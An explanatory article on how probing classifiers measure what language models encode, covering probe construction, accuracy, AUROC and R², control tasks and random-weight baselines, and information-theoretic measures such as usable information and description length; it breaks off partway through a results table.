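# Standardised probing protocols for comparing the internal representations of language models

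## What a probe is and what a study has to fix

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal states. A researcher runs texts through a trained language model and records its internal states as lists of numbers. The researcher then trains a second, far smaller model, called a probe, to use those numbers to predict a property of each text, such as the tense of the main verb or whether a statement is true. The probe's success on new examples measures the property's decodability. Whether a model represents everything a probe can decode is disputed. Researchers use probe scores to compare layers within one model and to compare models of different sizes and makers. Comparing models is harder, because a score depends on many decisions besides the choice of model, and studies make those decisions differently.

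Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on static word vectors, an older kind of representation that gives each word the same vector in every context. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did the same with image-recognition networks. They called their classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. When they trained probes to name the object in a photograph from successive stages of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage.

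Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, built ten probing tasks for language, covering properties from the length of a sentence to the depth of its grammatical tree. Each task had 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The tasks needed only one vector per sentence from a model, so they would work on any architecture, and the team released them hoping they would become a standard tool. Researchers have therefore wanted a common procedure almost since probing began. Many more studies followed (a review for the Holmes benchmark covered 274 of them), but most did not use a common procedure.

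### From text to activations

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, and the most common kind learns by predicting the next word of a text (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. At this point "bank" has the same vector in "the river burst its bank" as in "the robber left the bank".

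The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect the earlier word "river". The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

vector after layer 5 = vector after layer 4 + attention output + MLP output

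The vector after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The model uses the vector after the final layer to compute a probability for each possible next token.

An activation is the vector for one token at one point in the network. Its width is how many numbers it contains, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues. A model's depth is its number of layers; GPT-3 had 96. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models retrieve items from a list, covers modest-sized models with 30 layers and a width of 1,280. Ten tokens of text produce 300 residual-stream activations in such a model, or 384,000 numbers, and a probe usually takes only one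 or a few of those activations as input.

### Building and scoring a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For an activation with two numbers, x₁ and x₂:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The researcher collects labelled examples, records the language model's activations on them, and uses an optimisation routine to find the probe weights whose scores best fit the labels. For yes-or-no properties the method is usually logistic regression, which turns each score into a probability. The language model's own weights do not change. A difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation, because the researcher averages the activations of each class, subtracts one average from the other, and uses the result as the probe weights.

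Take an invented model with a width of two and six training sentences. The three in the past tense have activations (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5); the three in the present have (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, 2), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, 1), and a sentence's score is three times its first number plus its second. Here are four new sentences, with their scores along that direction and along another, (1, −1):

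| Sentence | Activation | Score along (3, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, past | (4, 2) | 14 | 2 |
| B, past | (7, 6) | 27 | 1 |
| C, present | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| D, present | (4, 5) | 17 | −1 |

Accuracy is the share of sentences the probe classifies correctly, and it requires a cut-off. Halfway between the two training averages the score along (3, 1) is 10. With that cut-off the probe gets A, B and C right and D wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. With a cut-off at zero, the rule in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), C goes wrong as well and accuracy drops to 50%, which is what guessing would give. (A cut-off at zero suits activations that centre on zero, and these do not.)

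AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The past sentence scores higher in three of the table's four past-present pairs, all except the pair A and D, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe mostly ranks negative examples above positive ones.

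Logistic regression would do better on this example. Within each class the two numbers rise and fall together, perhaps with sentence length, and the difference of means picks up some of that shared variation, which a trained probe can cancel. With a light penalty on large weights, logistic regression ends up close to the direction (1, −1), which separates all ten sentences by class.

Real models show the same gap, though not always. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a plain difference of means with one corrected for the spread within each class, using the same activations from three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the plain direction reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 and the corrected one 0.96 to 0.98. But Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found their difference-of-means probes about as accurate as logistic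 regression on simple true and false statements. The most likely explanation is that short, uniform statements vary less in ways other than truth, so a trained probe has less variation to cancel.

For properties that are quantities, such as the number of words in a sentence, the usual metric is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. If three sentences have 4, 6 and 8 words and the probe predicts 5, 6 and 7, its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 6, every time gives 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Perfect prediction gives 1, and a probe that does worse than always guessing the average gets a negative value.

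All these metrics need a held-out test set, meaning examples not used to fit the probe. A linear probe with 1,280 weights can classify almost any thousand training examples without error, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from a probe that overfits in this way would be meaningless. When splitting the data for the tense task, Conneau and colleagues also made sure that no target verb form occurred in both training and test sentences, since otherwise a probe could learn a list of verbs.

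### The choices behind a score

A protocol is the full set of choices used to turn a model and a property into a score. The table shows two protocols, the first from *Shifting Mechanisms* and the second from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used the second to study how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model encodes truth.

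| Choice | *Shifting Mechanisms* | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the property | an item's position in a list of 20 | truth, in five varieties from logical to ethical |
| Texts | lists of objects in boxes, in shuffled order | mostly machine-written true and false claims, filtered by hand |
| Prompt wording | "the … is in Box …" | the user asks for a fact; the claim is the reply |
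| Token position | the letter of the box | every token of the reply |
| Pooling | none | average over tokens |
| Layer | 15 of 30 | 33, after a search |
| Module | residual stream | residual stream |
| Type of probe | logistic regression | logistic regression, with a different penalty |
| Training data | 20,000 examples from 1,000 prompts | four fifths of each dataset (about 1,200 claims for most) |
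| Metric | accuracy, mean of eight repeats | AUROC, mean of five splits |
| Baseline | chance, 5% | chance, 0.5 |

Studies of one property differ in design nearly as much as studies of different properties do. Ying and colleagues list the designs of three earlier truth probes next to their own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained logistic regression on all tokens of empirical claims. Marks and Tegmark used a difference of means at the last token of curated statements. Burns and colleagues used contrasting pairs of statements and a method that needs no labels. If one of these teams had reported a higher score than the others on a newer model, readers could not have told whether the model or the design was responsible.

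Some of these choices change scores a lot. One is pooling, which reduces many token vectors to one. Conneau and colleagues tried two pooling methods on an older type of network with random, untrained weights, where the task was to tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Accuracy was 43.8% when they kept only the last vector and 88.8% when they took the largest value in each position across all the vectors. Pooling can also be part of the probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes an "attention probe" that learns how much weight to give each token. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that a fixed family of probes has made standardised comparisons possible, but that results remain sensitive to labelling and token position.

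Prompt wording can reverse a probe's result. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against what the user wanted. On ordinary true and false claims, this probe scored an AUROC of about 0.28, below the chance level of 0.5.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov, for example, asks whether a score of 87.8 in a hypothetical study is high or low. In the tense task of Conneau and colleagues, probes on an encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a vector) trained on English-French translation reached 89.5%, against 50% for guessing. But averaging static word vectors, which ignores word order, gave 89.1%, and the same encoder with random weights gave 89.2%. These baselines are high because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most other verbs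 in the sentence, so a probe can succeed without finding the main verb. Other studies use control tasks as a baseline, repeating the probing with randomly assigned labels.

A published score should therefore come with its whole protocol and some indication of how stable it is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend reporting results across random seeds and data splits. Practice varies here too. *Linear representations of grammaticality* reports results over 100 random draws of usually 1,600 sentences, while *Shifting Mechanisms* reports them over eight.

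### Why two models cannot share a probe

Two models usually can't be compared by applying the same probe to both, if only because their widths differ. A probe trained on a model of width 1,280 has 1,280 weights, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model produces activations with 8,192 numbers.

Equal width would not help, because the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave its behaviour unchanged. Suppose we rotate the invented model's residual stream by a quarter turn, so that (4, 2) becomes (−2, 4). All the tense information is still there, but the direction (1, −1), which had sorted the four test sentences perfectly, now has an AUROC of 0.25. Training a new probe on the rotated activations would give the direction (1, 1), which sorts the sentences perfectly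 again. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share coordinates.

Activation scale also differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the within-class variance of activations per dimension and found about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. This matters because most probe training includes a penalty with a fixed strength, and the same setting can produce different kinds of probe in the two models. In their family of probes, a penalty of 1 would be a hundred times the typical variance in Llama, which makes the probe almost a plain difference of means. In Gemma it would be less than 1/4,000 of the variance, so it would barely limit how much the probe corrects for spread.

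Probes can be transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models on 12,800 unlabelled neutral texts, then used it to transfer probes from one model to the other. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. If the target model's own probe scores 0.97, a transferred probe would score roughly 0.88 to 0.93. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, since AUROC values bunch together near 1; on a scale that measures the separation between the classes directly, the probes kept 65–79%. The models evidently encode truth and sentiment in related ways, but a comparison that relied on such maps would mix the quality of the map with the quality of the model.

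In practice each model gets its own probe, so a study can hold constant only the training procedure. That procedure needs a rule for choosing layers, because layer 14 is near the middle of one model and near the start of another. Sadeghi and Becker used relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the model's total number of layers. They chose about 44% in advance, which meant layer 14 of 32 in two models and layer 21 of 48 in the third. Ying and colleagues instead searched for the best layer in each model. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) avoids the choice by training a probe on every layer except the earliest and combining their outputs. It trained 31 probes for the shallowest of its four models and 59 for the deepest. Each rule is defensible, but the last two give deeper models more chances of a good score, which complicates testing whether bigger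 models encode a property better.

### Two senses of standardising

Standardising can mean that everyone follows one procedure, with the same texts, prompts, rule for choosing layers, type of probe and metric. It can also mean that scores are comparable, so that 0.9 indicates the same degree of the measured property in any two models. Researchers can agree on a procedure, but whether its scores are comparable across models has to be tested.

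The two aims can conflict. Because Llama and Gemma differ in scale, Sadeghi and Becker set their penalty as a multiple of each model's own variance. This makes the probes alike, although the raw penalties differ enormously between models. A protocol that prescribed the same raw penalty for every model would look more uniform but compare the models less fairly.

A shared procedure also does not ensure that models with the same score reached it in the same way. Conneau and colleagues took the labels for several tasks from an automatic parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. One task was to name a sentence's top-level phrase structure. They checked a sample by hand, estimated that the parser's labels were correct 84% of the time, and treated this as a reasonable upper bound on the score. Their translation-trained encoder scored 81.9%. Another encoder of the same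 design, trained to reproduce that parser's output, scored 89.6%. The data, probe and metric were the same for both encoders, but Conneau and colleagues attributed the higher score to the second encoder having learned the parser's mistakes.

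## Random-label experiments on the probe itself

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn a task from its labelled examples instead of reading the answer off the language model's activations. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, each word is labelled as a noun, a verb and so on. An activation for "dog" usually identifies the word, and a probe that can pick out the word can learn from the training examples that "dog" is a noun and "ran" a verb, and do the same for thousands of other words. Its accuracy would then be high even if the language model did nothing to group words into nouns and verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

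### Control tasks

As a remedy, Hewitt and Liang gave the probe a second task that it can solve only by memorising. The procedure for tagging has four steps.

1. List the word types in the data. A word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word type, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
3. Label every occurrence of a word with the tag its type has drawn, whatever the context. If "dog" draws "preposition", it is a preposition in every sentence.
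4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences labelled from the same list.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The language model cannot have learned the random list in advance, so the probe has to learn it. The same list labels the test sentences, so memorising it improves accuracy on new text, but only for words that also occurred in training.

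The second task was to predict dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked". For each word, the probe has to find the position of the word it depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A fixed random position would not work as a control label because sentences differ in length.

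### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran these tests on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, rather than transformer layers. They used about 40,000 training sentences and the first of ELMo's two context-dependent layers. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with MLP probes, which can combine an activation's numbers non-linearly. Edges involve pairs of words, so the simplest probe for them was bilinear, which scores a pair by multiplying the numbers in the two activations by each other and by learned weights. The MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. All results are in percentages or percentage points.

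| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's prose gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which switches off random inputs during training.)

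On tagging, the linear probe and the MLPs are equally accurate, but the MLPs learned the random labels almost as well as the real tags, so their 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is more selective, but it still got 71.2% of the random labels right. On edge prediction, the MLPs gain three to five points in accuracy but lose nearly all selectivity. Hewitt and Liang thought some of the gain was real, because the representations may encode sentence structure in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

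Shrinking the one-layer MLP probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 helped, reducing its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% while it still tagged 97.2% of words correctly. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help the MLPs on tagging.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorised words.

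### The untrained-model baseline

An older check keeps the real labels but replaces the model with a copy that has random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used it on recurrent networks of the same general kind as ELMo. With the full set of tagging data, probes reached about 97% accuracy on the best language models and 93.8% on an untrained network. With 1% of the data, probes on the language models still reached 94.8%, but probes on the untrained network's best context-dependent layer reached only 74.5%, below the 81.8% from giving each word its most common tag.

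Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so an untrained network's activations still identify a word and its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from an activation, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained models' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from better access to neighbouring words.

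A difference between a model and one untrained copy might be luck, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a statistical test. It trains probes on 100 random copies of the model and counts how many match or beat the score from the real one. If none do, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In BERT, a 2018 transformer, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer but never significantly beat probes on random copies. For tagging, only the middle layers passed the test. The test measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. Much of that information is already in the vectors the model looks up for each token, and it survives the random layers.

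The protocol also involves a choice of which weights to randomise. When *Dead Salmons* probed Pythia-160m, a small 2023 transformer, for the latitude and longitude of named places, it kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The R² was about 0.45 for the token vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. Randomising the token vectors as well would have given a different baseline.

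The baseline also differs from model to model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in single positions of the activation vector, without training a probe, and runs the same search on untrained copies of three recent models:

| Model | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 |

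Mistral has the highest raw score, but Qwen gains the most from training. The paper attributes Mistral's high baseline to its smaller vocabulary, so a ranking by raw score would partly reflect how each model's tokenizer splits text.

### The objection from *Probing via Prompting*

Control tasks rest on the assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 transformer with 117 million parameters. They used logistic regression, an MLP and a prompting probe, which puts 200 learned vectors in front of the text, keeps GPT-2's weights fixed, and takes the answer from the model's next-token prediction. They trained all three probes on real tags and on random tags, first with the trained GPT-2 and then with a copy whose weights they had randomly reset.

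| Probe | Trained: tagging | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: tagging | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two checks give conflicting results for the prompting probe. On the random model, it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself, but it has the worst selectivity of the three probes. Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the control task. Resetting GPT-2's weights lowered control accuracy by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the MLP and 67 for the prompting probe, so control accuracy does not depend only on the probe.

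The random-model check is less informative for the prompting probe, which works by steering GPT-2's computation, because a random network has no useful computation to steer. The probe's failure on a random network therefore does not prove that it learns little when attached to a trained model, and Li and colleagues themselves raise a similar explanation. But the drop for the two ordinary probes is enough to support the point about control tasks.

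Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network placed on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The linear probe's control accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, was 75.7% on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Random weights made the control task easier here, whereas they made it harder in GPT-2. The studies differ in architecture and in which weights were random, so the cause is unclear, but in both cases control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

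This is a serious problem for comparisons between models. Suppose probes tag parts of speech with 95% accuracy from either of two models, but score 60% on the control task with one model and 75% with the other. Their selectivities are 35 and 20 points. Because the tagging scores are equal, the whole gap comes from how easily a probe can recognise individual words in each model's activations. Width matters too, because wider activations give a linear probe more weights to fit random labels. Selectivity is safer for choosing between probes on one fixed set of activations. A comparison of models should report the real-task, control and untrained-model scores separately, so that readers can see which produces a difference.

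### Random labels on current models

Barez and colleagues still present high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes a property. But many recent studies that report a random-label control run a different test from Hewitt and Liang's.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes on seven models to detect four concepts, including ambition and envy, in short texts. The models were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B). As a check, they randomised either the training labels or the activations (by feeding the model random tokens). Accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer, and they concluded that the probes were not learning the concepts on their own.

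The conclusion does not follow, because these probes were scored on the true labels of the test set. A probe trained on coin flips will get about half of those right however much it has memorised. In Hewitt and Liang's version, the random list also labels the test words, so memorisation shows up as a high score.

Two other results from the same study are more informative. Cutting the ambition probe from 4,096 weights to 40, by compressing Llama's layer-15 activations, lowered its accuracy from 91% to 78%, so a probe with little capacity to memorise still does well. Averaging Llama's token vectors before the first layer gave 87% accuracy, which suggests that much of the score comes from the texts' word choice.

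Shuffling labels example by example has the same limitation. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-class task on 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels, where guessing gives 0.333. Subtracting nearly the same number from every model's accuracy cannot correct a comparison between models. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), attention probes predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with 87.98% accuracy, against 31.85% for linear probes. Attention probes trained on random labels did no better than chance, which the paper takes as evidence that the probes read out information and do no extra computation. But probes trained on random labels would be expected to perform at chance even if they did extra computation.

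A control has to offer the probe a shortcut that also works on the test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea well to probes that separate "recovering" from "failed" states along a model's step-by-step reasoning. Such a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC lead of about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B.

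Even the formula varies between papers. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides the difference between the task and control scores by the control score, and gives 0.5 as an example of a high value. On that scale, ELMo's linear tagging probe would score 0.37 and a perfect probe only 0.40, because the control score is so high (71.2%).

### What selectivity can correct

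Selectivity corrects for one shortcut, memorising a label for each word, and it works best when that shortcut could plausibly produce the score. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) applied Hewitt and Liang's controls to 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Selectivity was negative throughout for two properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the grammatical tree. These properties depend on context, so a fixed random label for each word was easier to learn than the true one. The real scores still rose during training, and a negative value here does not mean that the models lack the information.

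For properties such as how common a word sequence is, Wang and colleagues put different sequences in the training and test sets. Memorising the training sequences doesn't help on such a test set, and the control probe's R² was negative. Selectivity, which is the real score minus the control score, was therefore higher than the real score. A split like this makes the control unnecessary, because the test set already rules out memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses such a split. Its probes counted letters in words absent from their training data, with accuracy above 80% at most layers.

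In many of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the control scores barely changed over training, even though the first measurement was taken after one training step, when the network was still close to random. This differs from the large drop in GPT-2. How much control accuracy depends on the model seems to vary with the setup, which is a reason to measure it each time.

Random labels don't reveal whether a probe is relying on a property that correlates with the target. In the tense task of Conneau and colleagues, a probe that used only verbs other than the main verb would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high.

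Researchers also disagree about whether memorising should count against a probe at all. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one label in the control. The best solution to the control task is then a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at building one, even though knowing a language includes knowing thousands of individual words. The paper recommends studying how easily a probe can extract a property. Later work tried to measure this as description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations.

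## Mathematical accounts of what a probe score measures

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommended studying ease of extraction because of a proof that, with a good enough probe, practically every language model would get the same score. The proof treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Settling a yes-no property with equally common values takes 1 bit, and choosing among four equally common labels takes 2. In general the uncertainty, or entropy, is the average of −log₂ p over the labels, where p is how often a label occurs. The mutual information between labels T and activations R is

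I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the labels, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the labels that remains after making the best possible use of the activations. Nobody can observe H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Better probes give closer limits, so the paper advises using the best-performing probe available, however complex, whereas Hewitt and Liang had preferred selective probes.

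### The data-processing argument

The proof has three steps.

1. A computation on some data cannot add information about a label. (This is the data-processing inequality.) A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they hold no more information about any property than the sentence does.
2. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same activations, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences.
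3. Someone with unlimited resources could therefore work back from the activations to the sentence. Working back is also a computation, so the sentence holds no more information than the activations do.

If a model's activations differ from sentence to sentence, they contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. A perfect probe would measure that amount, so it would give the same result for a large model, a small one or an untrained copy. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that giving each sentence a unique number and using that number as the representation would do just as well.

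The mathematics is sound, but real probes are imperfect. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe 0.23. In six other languages, BERT left as much uncertainty as fastText or more (in Turkish, 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText). In theory, BERT can't leave more, because its activations identify the word, which is enough to look up the fastText vector. The paper attributes the discrepancy to limited training data. Its scores therefore partly reflect how hard the information was to learn, which mutual information does not measure.

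Pimentel and Cotterell, who co-wrote that paper, revised its account in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). Mutual information assumes that the true probabilities are known, so they instead measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. By this measure, processing can add information, and information can be negative. When they trained probes to label grammatical relations from very few examples, using activations from BERT and similar models gave worse predictions than ignoring the activations, because the probes overfitted to the high-dimensional vectors. This did not happen with FastText.

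### Usable information

The main reply to the data-processing argument is that probing should measure what a limited reader can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but decrypting it makes the topic far easier to predict. Their measure, V-information, replaces the ideal reader with a chosen set of predictors, V:

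I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can reach with the activations R, where p is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct value of T. H_V(T) is the lowest average that any predictor in V can reach without the activations. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) is ordinary mutual information.

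Suppose an activation has two numbers, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a sentence is in the past tense exactly when the two numbers match. The mutual information between the activation and the tense is 1 bit. Under log loss, a linear probe can do no better than give each tense a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. Now suppose the next layer multiplies the two numbers, which a linear probe can't do, and stores the product in a third position. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the usable information for linear probes is now 1 bit too.

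Some familiar metrics can be related to V-information. For example, Xu and colleagues show that for one family of linear predictors, V-information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the labels.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They treat the choice of probe family V as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property, which researchers should justify on grounds outside the theory. Their method, conditional probing, uses V-information to measure what activations add to a baseline. It trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtracts the first score from the second. A model's score does not fall because it drops information that the baseline already supplies.

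Hewitt and Liang left open whether ELMo's first context-dependent layer looks better for tagging than the second only because it identifies words more clearly. Conditional probing helps answer this. When Hewitt and colleagues used the usual method of subtracting the word vectors' score from each layer's score, the first layer added 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the gap came from information already in the word vectors.

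Usable information is measured in bits, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls comparison on this common scale the framework's key strength. For linear probes with no limit on their weights, rotating or rescaling the activations also leaves the true value unchanged, which removes two of the obstacles to comparing models. Differences in width remain a problem, because a wider model has a larger family of linear probes. Protocol designers must either accept this difference or compress all activations to the same width, and the theory does not determine which they should do.

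Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate from a limited sample shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the probe family. In their bound for linear regression with capped weights, the possible error also grows with the square of the longest activation vector's length. The same number of examples therefore gives a weaker guarantee for a model with larger activations.

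Scores in bits are also hard to compare across properties, because the properties can differ in entropy. *Bird's Eye* (2021) makes this point about mutual information for different kinds of grammatical graph. A gain of half a bit means more for a yes-no property than for one with 45 labels.

### Description length

V-information depends on the best predictor in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that predictor. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a score that also reflects the effort of finding it. The score is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe assigns probability p, so a label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 takes 2.

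The receiver does not have the trained probe, so the code must somehow pay for it. In the online code, both sides train it as they go:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
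4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, … up to t_S = n, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. The compression ratio compares this with sending every label without a probe:

compression = n log₂ K / L

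Take two invented models, A and B, and a property with four labels and 80 examples:

| Labels sent | Examples used for training | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 |
| All 80 | | | 50 | | 65 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 160 bits, so the compression ratio is 3.2 for A and about 2.5 for B. The final probes predict equally well, but a probe needs fewer examples to learn the property from A than from B.

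Voita and Titov also use a variational code, whose length directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. This code also removes units the probe does not need. They tested both codes on ELMo with the real tags and Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives results for the online code, with lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Length: real | Length: random | Compression: real | Compression: random |
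|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 53.1 | 9.9 |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 44.3 | 7.1 |

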